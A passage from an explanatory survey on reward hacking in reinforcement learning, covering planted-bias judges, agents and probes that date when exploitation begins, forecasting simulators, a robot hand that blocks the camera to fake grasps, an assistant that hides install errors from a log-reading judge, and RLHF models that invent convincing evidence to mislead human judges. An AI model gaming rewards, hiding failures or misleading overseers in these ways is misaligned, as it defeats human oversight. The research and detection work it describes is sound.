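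Some of the findings should carry over to fitted rewards. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common whatever the source of the reward, so the policy has to produce an exploit by chance before the exploit can spread. Counting a behaviour in the training logs also works the same way. The timing is less likely to carry over, because a planted fault stays the same throughout training, whereas the errors of a fitted reward tend to grow as the policy moves away from the labelled behaviour, and online labelling keeps changing them. A more thorough set of tests can also settle whether a program works, but summaries and counselling replies have no equivalent check.

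### A judge with a planted bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to follow detailed instructions and to answer health questions. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge gives each response a clean score against the rubric. Another judge looks only for a planted feature, such as a stock phrase, and adds a bonus when it finds one:

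training score = clean score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The policy trains on the sum, and the researchers record the two parts separately.

They planted one of four features in each run: certain words or phrases, a warm tone, praise for the response itself, or a fixed three-part structure. They tested each feature on two kinds of task, making eight runs. In six, the training score kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. No exploitation emerged in the other two: the warm tone in the instruction tasks and the three-part structure in the health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features are too rare in such responses for the policy to have found them in time.

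The clean score comes from a language model judge with its own biases, so it is not the true reward. Wang and colleagues also tested the trained models on benchmarks. Training on the clean score alone raised the result on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, the result fell to 36.1. It was 44.4 with the bonus for a stock phrase and 43.2 with the bonus for a warm tone, both worse than after clean training but slightly better than before any training. Whether those two runs count as exploitation therefore depends on the baseline.

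### Two conditions for onset

Wang and colleagues date the onset of exploitation with two measurements. One is the reward gap at training step t, the average difference between the two scores over that step's N responses:

G(t) = (1/N) Σ (training score − clean score)

Because the bonus is either 0 or 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means 20% of the responses earned the bonus. The other measurement, M(t), is the share of top-scoring responses (those with a training score of at least 0.99) that show the feature. A text-matching program checks each of these responses for the feature.

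After smoothing both measurements over five steps, they look for the first step at which both have reached their thresholds. Any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so they try three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They take the most common of the 12 resulting steps as the onset, and the earliest and latest as its range.

The gap between results on a weak test and a secure one could mislead if used alone. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, in coding experiments, the gap also opened when honest attempts that contained bugs passed the weak test.

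| Task | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health | Stock closing phrase | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part structure | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

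Neither condition requires the clean score to have stopped rising. The onset is when the policy has begun to collect the bonus regularly, which may be before its responses get worse.

The odds ratio in the last column helps explain why warm phrases spread so much earlier than self-praise. It measures how strongly a feature is associated with success during the first 60 steps, where Wang and colleagues define success as a clean score above 0.5. Suppose 20% of successful responses and 30% of failed ones contain self-praise. The odds of self-praise are then 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 for successful responses and 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43 for failed ones, so the odds ratio is about 0.58. A ratio below 1 means the feature accompanies failure more often than success, so training on the rubric discourages it. Within each task, a higher ratio always went with an earlier onset, though each task had only three runs.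 If fitted rewards follow the same pattern, a policy should first exploit features that usually accompany good responses, which often include length.

Features spread at different speeds after onset. The three-part structure took about 140 steps to go from a prevalence of 20% to 30%, far longer than the other features, and changing the size of the bonus made no difference. Qwen3-4B apparently had difficulty producing this structure. When a prompt asked for each feature directly, the model produced the structure only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the others. A slow rise gives an operator more time to react but makes the onset harder to define, which is why the range for this run covers 142 steps.

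### An agent that reads the training log

An operator can't calculate the reward gap, because it depends on the clean score. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether a language-model agent could find the onset of exploitation from records an operator would have: the step number, prompt, response, training score and rubric. Their agent, RHDA, can read responses from any step, count words and patterns, run Python code and keep a list of hypotheses. In successful runs it compared early and late responses, proposed a shortcut, measured how common the shortcut was at several steps and then searched the interval in which it became more common. If the shortcut only ever becomes more common, halving the interval seven times narrows 640 steps to five.

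They compared RHDA with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent that read the same logs without RHDA's specialised tools, and with two fixed monitors. The monitors read three responses, including the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced training steps. The monitors' averages below cover only the runs in which they raised an alarm.

| Detector | Average distance from the onset (steps) | Average distance outside the range (steps) | Runs missed |
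|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 20 | 2 | 0 of 6 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 3 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 33 | 13 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with three Claude models | 45 to 70 | 14 to 55 | 0 of 6 |
| Fixed monitor | 72 | 57 | 3 of 6 |
| Fixed monitor with training scores | 100 | 85 | 3 of 6 |

Claude Code was less accurate than RHDA when both used the same language model, so RHDA's tools and procedure must account for some of its advantage. Both monitors missed all three health runs. A polite closing or an invitation to ask more questions looks normal in any one answer, as does the stock opening in the counselling replies, and a reader notices the habit only by comparing answers from different training steps. Seeing the training score did not help the monitors, and in one instruction run both reported exploitation more than 140 steps too early.

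The test was easier than monitoring a live run because RHDA read complete logs after training had ended, including late responses in which the exploit was obvious. It could date the onset accurately from these logs, but that doesn't show how soon it would raise an alarm during training. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test couldn't measure a false-alarm rate. Each run also had only one planted bias.

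RHDA sometimes found when exploitation began but misidentified the cause. One version located the onset of self-praise in the health answers to within one step, but attributed it to a formatting template. RHDA also needed enough tool calls to examine the steps between the first and the last. In an exploratory run with another language model, the agent read little besides those two steps and placed the onset at step 631, the end of the log, instead of step 116. With enough calls, an investigation used about 1.7 million tokens and cost about five cents at the prices Wang and colleagues paid.

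Other detectors require more than the log. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes six detectors for agents in games, robotics simulators and similar tasks. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, 78.4% of their alarms were correct and they detected 81.7% of the exploits. But two of the six compare the training reward with the true reward, and an operator doesn't have the true reward. In January 2026 the same team revised the paper as *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The first version's results are not evidence about the stress tests named in the new title.

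### How many rollouts someone has to read

A person or program that reads rollouts early in training may simply not come across the exploit. If a share p of rollouts contains it, and the rollouts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an exploit occurs in a fraction p of rollouts, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) rollouts. That is 14 rollouts if the exploit's rate is 20%, 299 if it is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. For rare exploits, 3/p gives nearly the same answer.

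These numbers are minimums, because a reader may see an exploit without recognising it. If that happens half the time, finding an exploit that occurs at a rate of 1% takes 598 rollouts. Many responses to one prompt are less informative than the same number of responses to different prompts, since an exploit may work on only a few prompts. Even at a rate of 20%, roughly the level at which CHERRL dates the onset, the three responses that a fixed monitor reads at one step will all lack the feature 51% of the time.

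Training has no such shortage of examples. In the standard setup of *SimHack*, the policy writes 256 responses per step. If 0.1% of them are exploits, 100 steps produce about 26, and the learning algorithm can reinforce each one. A person who reads 299 of those 25,600 responses at random has a 26% chance of seeing at least one exploit.

Reading the highest-scoring rollouts first can shorten the search, because an exploit that training will spread usually has to score well. To estimate the benefit using CHERRL's scoring, suppose clean scores fall evenly between 0 and 1, and 1% of responses have the planted feature. A response without the feature needs a clean score of 0.99 to count as top-scoring, which 1% reach. A response with the feature gets a bonus, so it needs only 0.49, which 51% reach. About a third of the top-scoring responses then have the feature, so reading eight gives a 95% chance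 of seeing it. Finding those eight takes about 530 responses, but software scores them all and a person reads only the eight.

The advantage shrinks when the reward's error is smaller. With a bonus of 0.05 instead of 0.5, only about 6% of top-scoring responses would have the feature, and the person would have to read 51 of them. An exploit can also spread without appearing among the top-scoring rollouts, as opening the wrong drawer did in the robot task, so reading some randomly chosen rollouts as well is safer.

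### Sampling exploits while they are still rare

If an exploit occurs once in a million responses, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about three million. EleutherAI tried to avoid this by importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects the count. The researchers write the first few words of a model's reasoning for it, choosing words that lead towards an exploit, and let the model complete the response. They then estimate the exploit's natural rate as the average of

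E × p(opening) / q(opening)

E is 1 if the response is an exploit and 0 otherwise. Here, p is the probability that the model itself would write the opening, and q is the probability that the source of the openings would write it.

In an invented example, the source always supplies the same opening, so q is 1. The model would write this opening on its own once in 100,000 responses, and it exploits the test in 20% of the completions that follow it. The estimated rate is 0.2 × 0.00001, or two in a million. A few dozen completions then replace about 1.5 million ordinary responses. But the estimate leaves out every exploit that starts with different words, so it will be too low unless the source supplies the openings that lead to most exploits.

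EleutherAI obtained its openings from a copy of the model. It fine-tuned the copy on coding problems paired with solutions that cheat, with no reasoning in between, and then let it reason before answering. This training never directly changed the reasoning, so the copy's wording stayed close to the original model's. The original model assigned lower probabilities to openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 than to the copy's. Sonnet's five-word openings led to an exploit 0.5% of the time, compared with 4.1% for the copy's.

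EleutherAI gave GPT-OSS-20b coding problems, each with a checking program open to one of 26 kinds of exploit and a hint about how to use that exploit. It trained the model directly on examples of some kinds and tested it on others. It didn't use reinforcement learning because its earlier attempts with other models had produced exploits very slowly unless the prompt asked for them. At each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), EleutherAI also generated up to 64 ordinary responses per problem to obtain true exploit rates for comparison.

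| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Importance-sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | About 100,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.3% | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.45% | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 1.1% | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 6.6% | 5 times too low |
| 76 | 35% | 4 times too high |

The last estimate was 1.4, which is impossible for a probability. This can happen when a few openings with very large weights dominate the average.

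The early estimates were low because the copy's openings described deliberate cheating, which most early exploits did not involve. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning in 62.5% of the 56 exploits contained no word like "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, the share had fallen to 16.7% of 192 exploits. EleutherAI describes the early exploits as looking accidental, with ordinary reasoning that happened to end in code the checking program wrongly accepted. An operator who searches the model's reasoning for signs of intent would miss most exploits early on, when finding them would be most useful.

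The trend in the estimates was still informative. EleutherAI measured how steeply each estimate rose over the first few checkpoints and used the slope to predict whether the model would eventually use that kind of exploit in more than 10% of responses. It did in six of the 16 cases. In pairings of a case that later passed 10% with one that didn't, the first had the steeper slope 90% of the time with the cutoff at about checkpoint 5, and every time with the cutoff at about checkpoint 14. Estimates made with openings from an unrelated model reached 82% by the later cutoff, and those made with Claude's openings did no better than guessing.

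This prediction was much easier than a real one, as EleutherAI acknowledges. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model that was learning to cheat from models that weren't. The method also requires access to the model's word probabilities, a program that recognises successful exploits, and example exploits for training the copy. An operator could obtain the probabilities, but would have examples only of exploits that somebody had already thought of.

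### Asking the model about known exploits

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for a warning of exploitation in a model's answers to questions about exploits. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming contest problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. The test suite was incomplete and had three loopholes, one of which let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to any answer. They used a complete suite, kept out of training, to check whether the programs worked. They counted a program as an exploit if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete suite and less than 10% on the complete one.

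Their measure, PRIME, covers three abilities: judging whether a program solves the problem, predicting whether the incomplete tests will accept it, and identifying the loophole. They showed every checkpoint the same set of known exploits and asked a question to test each ability. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of exploits for which all three answers earned at least 4.

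The abilities appeared in that order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Beigi and colleagues count exploitation as sustained when its rate is at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, which happened at about step 164. The combined PRIME score passed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier. They call 0.35 a descriptive threshold and report that nearby values give the same order. An operator who had to choose a threshold before seeing the run might get more or less than 40 steps of warning, or a false alarm.

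Checkpoints that looked harmless, with an exploitation rate below 5%, provide better evidence. After another 20 steps, the rate was only 5% for those with low PRIME scores but had risen to 37% for those with high scores. The score therefore added information that counting exploits could not provide.

But a high score shows that a model can recognise an exploit, not that it will use one. Once exploitation had reached 40%, Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of the model to training on the complete tests. Exploitation fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73, so the score would have overpredicted exploitation under the corrected reward. When they switched back to the faulty tests, exploitation returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. An operator who repairs a reward and sees the exploits disappear should therefore not assume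 that the model has lost the ability to use them.

The model's reasoning changed during training in much the same way as in EleutherAI's experiment. At step 40, its reasoning described 82% of the known exploits as correct solutions. By step 200 that had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the reasoning included a statement that the output was wrong. About a third of the loophole recognition found by asking the model directly did not appear in the reasoning it wrote while solving problems.

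Beigi and colleagues also measured the three abilities from the model's activations and detected each a few steps earlier than by using questions. This version can't yet warn an operator during a first run because it compares each checkpoint with patterns taken from step 200, well after exploitation was established. The operator would need patterns from a previous run that also fit the new one.

Both versions depend on labelled exploits, which Beigi and colleagues identified with the complete tests. Without such tests, people would have to label the exploits. In preference-based training, one source of labelled exploits could be responses that people rejected despite a high fitted reward, such as those ReQueST's search is designed to find. The study covers only code and three known loopholes, so it doesn't show whether a model's answers about one exploit would predict a different one.

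### Forecasting onset from smaller runs

Before a full training run, an operator could train a small model on the same tasks and see when it begins to exploit the reward. But a larger model, or the same model with a different learning rate, may behave differently. *SimHack* uses small runs to fit a simulator that predicts when exploitation will begin for larger models and other settings.

Its experiments used Qwen3 models and programming problems from the website LeetCode. In the main version, the model could write its own test function and earn full reward by passing it. The onset is the first step at which at least half of the responses are exploits, a much later point than in CHERRL. The difference can matter a great deal when an exploit spreads slowly, as the three-part structure did in CHERRL.

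The simulator contains no language model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that a response will be correct, an exploit or something else. At each simulated step, it draws responses to a batch of problems and then adjusts the probabilities for all problems. In simplified form, the rule is

new probability ∝ a × old probability + b

Both a and b depend on the responses just drawn. Here, a strengthens or weakens what the model already tends to do, and b represents the effect of one problem on another. For example, reward for cheating on one problem can make cheating more likely on others. The simulator learns these effects from real runs. Repeating the simulation with new random draws gives a range of training steps at which exploitation might begin.

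The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then predicted when exploitation would begin in a model with 4 billion parameters under eight training recipes, which differed in the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of responses per problem. Each recipe also had ten real runs, which the researchers had not used to fit the simulator. For comparison, they used five of the real runs to predict the other five.

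| | SimHack | Five real runs of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation with the real order of recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Error score for the 20th percentile of onsets | 0.079 | 0.083 |

A simulator can estimate the onset more accurately than real runs because it produced 100 runs per recipe, compared with five real ones. The onset varies so much between runs of the same recipe that the median of five is only a rough estimate. The simulator's errors for individual recipes ranged from 0% to 19%. Both methods had zero error on one recipe, probably because its runs never reached the onset and the last training step was recorded for all of them. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

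The last row of the table matters most to an operator who wants to stop in time. By the median onset, exploits already dominate in half of all runs. The 20th percentile is an earlier and safer stopping point, but the simulator was hardly better than five real runs at predicting it. The simulator did need much less computing. The ten small runs together took about 133 hours on one graphics processor, while a single run of the larger model took about 49.

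The researchers also used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems. In real training, the four orders they selected delayed the onset of exploitation by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard ones. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, tended to make exploitation begin earlier. So did generating more responses per problem, which is consistent with a rare exploit being more likely to appear in a larger sample. An exploit that occurs in 1% of responses has about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 responses, and about a 47% chance in 64.

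Delaying the onset leaves the loophole in place, so the operator still has to stop the run before exploits take over. The operator also needs many labels. Before training, the researchers collected 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, about a million in all. Using tests hidden from the model, software sorted these and every response in the small runs into correct solutions, exploits and other responses. For preference-based tasks, people or another detector would have to do the sorting, and any exploit they missed would enter the simulation as a correct answer or an ordinary mistake.

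## When human judges are misled: a robot hand and persuasive answers

Many of the checks described so far rely on a person to watch a rollout or read a response and judge whether it is good. This works when the failure is obvious, as with a robot that runs in circles or a Pong agent that never scores, but not when the failure looks like success.

### A hand in front of the object

OpenAI gave an early example in *Learning from human preferences*, its June 2017 announcement of Christiano and colleagues' method. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

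This works because a camera records the direction of each point but not its distance. A hand 80 cm from the camera can cover an object 100 cm away just as a hand at the object would. The nearer hand looks 25% larger, but a viewer who doesn't know how large it should look could easily miss that.

The false grasp is also easier to find than a real one. Suppose viewers accept any position within 2 cm of the line of sight, anywhere in the last 50 cm before the object. Those positions fill about 630 cubic centimetres. The positions within 2 cm of the object fill about 34, and from there the hand still has to close its fingers properly. An agent that explores at random will usually come across the false grasp first. It needs no information about the camera or the viewer, because the labels reward the position.

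The labels were wrong here because people preferred clips in which the hand only seemed to hold the object. Online labelling can't fix that, since people would make the same mistake about each new clip. Held-out accuracy could still be high, and a new agent trained on the frozen reward could learn the same trick.

To address this, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The post gives no success rates from before or after the change. A synthetic labeller that reads the hand's position from the simulator would not make this mistake, so experiments with such labellers can't reveal this kind of failure.

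### When judges see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analysed the general problem. A judge sees only an observation of a rollout, such as a camera image or a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. G is the rollout's true return, and G_obs is the return the judge expects, averaged over everything the judge thinks may have happened.

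Suppose that a given rollout always produces the same observation, and that the judge compares rollouts by their expected returns according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Even with unlimited labels, the usual fitting procedure then recovers G_obs instead of G, and training favours the policy with the highest average G_obs. The judge can make two kinds of error about a rollout:

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

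underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, neither of which requires the agent to intend anything. Both compare a policy with the one that is truly best. A policy shows deceptive inflation if the judge overestimates it more on average than the best policy and it also looks better to the judge. It shows overjustification if the judge underestimates it less than the best policy but its true return is lower, so it gives up real performance for a better impression.

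They prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look equally good, the first must show at least one of these failures. The reason is that

average G_obs = average G + average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy that looks best has a higher average G_obs than the truly best one but a lower average G. Human judges must therefore overestimate its G more, or underestimate it less, than they do for the truly best policy.

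In one example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The judge reads only the log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so a failed CUDA installation leaves the same log as no attempt.

Installing both the driver and CUDA is worth 11, and installing only the driver without attempting CUDA is worth 1. If the driver installs but CUDA fails, the total is −4 if the error is visible in the log and −5 if the assistant hides it. Suppose CUDA installs half the time, and a judge who sees only the driver in the log thinks a hidden failure is as likely as no attempt. To that judge, the log looks worth 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2.

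| Policy | True average return | Return as it looks to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors, because a hidden failure looks to the judge like −2 and an admitted one like −4. This would reverse only if the judge suspected that more than five in six of these logs came from hidden failures.

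A very suspicious judge can cause the opposite problem. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after installing the driver, for a reward of 1. But a judge who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure values that choice at −4.4. The same judge correctly values trying CUDA with full logging at −2.5, so training favours the attempt. This is called overjustification, because the assistant makes an attempt that will probably fail only to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

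In small simulations, Lang and colleagues also built the judge's beliefs into the fitting procedure. This produced the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary fitting had not. In the fourth, which used the numbers in the table, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the labels can't determine separate values for the two behaviors. The method also needs an accurate model of the judge's beliefs, which may differ from person to person.

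### Wrong answers that people approved

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a language model's mistakes harder for people to notice. They used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each.

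The QuALITY judges were 35 native English speakers experienced in reading and question-answering, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. For APPS, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Judges were paid more for correct decisions, never saw the same question twice and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training.

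Wen and colleagues trained the QuALITY model on two fitted rewards. The general one came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two language models. The task-specific one came from people's judgements of similar arguments. For programs, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

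| | Wrong answers approved, before → after training | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| APPS | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The first column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance.

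The judges paid at least as much attention after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes for QuALITY both times, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. In each of the three comparisons, at least 71% of judges made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result did not depend on a few gullible people.

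Before training, the QuALITY model's errors were often easy to spot because it invented irrelevant evidence or argued for both answers at once. Afterwards, it argued consistently and invented more convincing quotations and statistics. The trained APPS model wrote programs with more complicated structure and fewer separate functions, which made errors harder to find by reading. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models directly on correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

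### A dispute over the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examined the code and found problems with the QuALITY training. The software cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, between 86% and 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages, much as the Feeding robot's reward network couldn't observe the food. So the policy could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

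They first reproduced the original training result with the general reward, in which the fitted reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

The missing text was only part of the explanation. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling. They count this run as free of reward hacking. But if the fitted reward still rose, the policy may have been learning to make its answers more convincing without getting more of them right.

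Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately included shortened text and limited information, which are part of realistic supervision. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention either. They also found that the software had cut off about 35% of the APPS prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. They didn't retrain the APPS model or the QuALITY model with the task-specific reward, and they didn't repeat the study with human judges.

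The original study is still good evidence that diligent people can miss errors in a persuasive answer, because real people approved more of the wrong answers, and the QuALITY judges had the passages in front of them. But the reanalysis makes it weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such answers, because a policy that can earn reward by being correct is under less pressure to learn persuasion. The models were also small and are now old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems.

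### More views, more time and fresh judges

A second camera at a different angle would have shown the gap between the robot hand and the object. If the cameras' viewing directions differ by an angle θ, a gap of d appears in the second image as a sideways gap of roughly d × sin θ. For a 20 cm gap, a second camera 10 degrees from the first shows about 3.5 cm, while one at a right angle shows the full 20 cm.

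An operator can use the second view for labelling, which removes the reward for this false grasp, or keep it for checks only. If the labellers never see the second view, training does not reward behaviour for looking good from that angle, but the labels stay wrong until somebody makes the check.

Extra time helps when the judge already has the necessary information. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so the QuALITY judges could read only about a fifth of it in three minutes. The people who established the correct answers had no time limit. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit, so we can't tell from their results how much longer judges would need. More time would have made little difference for the robot hand, because the original image didn't show depth.

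Judges who took no part in labelling the training data can catch errors that come from one group's habits. For example, they might not share the preference for promising exploration that created reward pits in Atari. But the QuALITY judges who approved wrong answers hadn't labelled the training data either, since the general reward came from Chatbot Arena users. A new judge with the same view and the same time limit is likely to be misled in the same ways. It would help more to choose judges who know something the labellers didn't, such as people who have already read the whole passage.

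An operator can also test how easily judges are fooled by including clips with known outcomes, some of which show the hand deliberately placed in front of the object by a person. The share of these staged clips that judges approve shows how well they detect that trick, but may not show how well they would detect a different one.

Wen and colleagues ran into this limitation when testing a detector that reads a language model's activations. Earlier researchers had used this kind of detector on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, and it ranked a flawed program as more suspicious than a sound one 99.3% of the time. On the models Wen and colleagues studied, a version of the same detector did little better than guessing.

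### Measuring the outcome directly

An operator can test a rollout's result directly rather than judge whether it looks successful. For example, the operator can check whether a robot has grasped an object by having it lift the object, and whether an assistant has installed CUDA by running a CUDA program on the computer instead of relying on the log.

In one of Wen and colleagues' programming examples, the judge approved the worse of two incorrect programs. The trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The starting model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

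If a scale under the object records a success whenever the weight disappears, the hand can also succeed by knocking the object off the table. Checking whether the object is still in the air two seconds later rules that out. The operator should also keep this measurement out of training, at least until it has proved hard to cheat.

A few measurements can be enough to detect faked grasps. If the agent fakes every grasp, a single attempt to lift the object exposes it. If the agent fakes only some, the operator can measure the results of a random sample of the rollouts that judges approved. If all 30 rollouts in a sample are real successes, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of approved rollouts are failures.

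Such checks can also improve the labels. In the installation example, an assistant that always tries CUDA and hides its errors produces a silent log only when it has failed. Judges who learn this from a few checks would soon suspect a hidden failure behind more than five in six of these logs, and their labels would no longer favour hiding errors. Lang and colleagues make the related theoretical point that a judge who knew exactly which policy the agent was following and reasoned perfectly would have a correct estimate of that policy.

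The outcomes of some tasks can't be measured quickly. The effect of a counselling reply may not become clear for months. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many low-effort judgements based on partial information with a few high-effort ones based on full information. For example, a supervisor could review a few complete conversations while other judges compare single replies.

### Video-language models as viewers

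A model that accepts both images and text could watch many more rollouts than people can. Guan, Zhou and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4V in *Task Success is not Enough* (January 2024). They collected 175 videos of household tasks, most filmed with a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot's gripper. In the bad videos, the gripper completed its task in an undesirable way, such as handing somebody scissors points first, while the good videos had no such fault.

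GPT-4V received up to 30 frames from each video and had to describe anything undesirable. It often described events that had not happened, so Guan and colleagues ran a second version of the test in which people pointed out these errors and the model revised its criticisms.

| | GPT-4V alone | After people checked the events |
|---|---|---|
| Bad videos it criticised | 93.0% | 78.1% |
| Good videos it criticised | 93.9% | 1.8% |
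| Recall: share of the known faults it found | 69.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision: share of its criticisms that were valid | 62.2% | 98.0% |

The recall and precision figures cover only the bad videos, so on their own they make GPT-4V look more useful than it was. It criticised good and bad videos about equally often, so a criticism gave an operator no information about whether anything was wrong. After people had checked the events, a criticism raised the probability of a real fault from 50% to about 98%, assuming half of all videos are bad. But that result depends on those people making no mistakes, and finding a reliable program to replace them is a separate problem.

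GPT-4V did better when it compared two videos. When one was good and the other bad, it preferred the good one 95.6% of the time. But when both were good or both were bad, it always invented a reason to rank one above the other. An operator who used it to compare an agent's rollout with a demonstration would therefore get a preference even if the two were equally good. Newer models may better recognise what happens in a video, so these figures are best treated as an early baseline.

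Better recognition wouldn't solve the problem of the robot hand. Annotators could see the faults in the videos Guan and colleagues used in their test, but the original view of the hand hid the gap between it and the object from people, and would also hide it from a model given only that view. Guan and colleagues suggest adding depth maps, sound and readings from the robot's sensors to the video. A depth map would show the hand's distance from the object, and a touch sensor would register whether the fingers had closed on anything.
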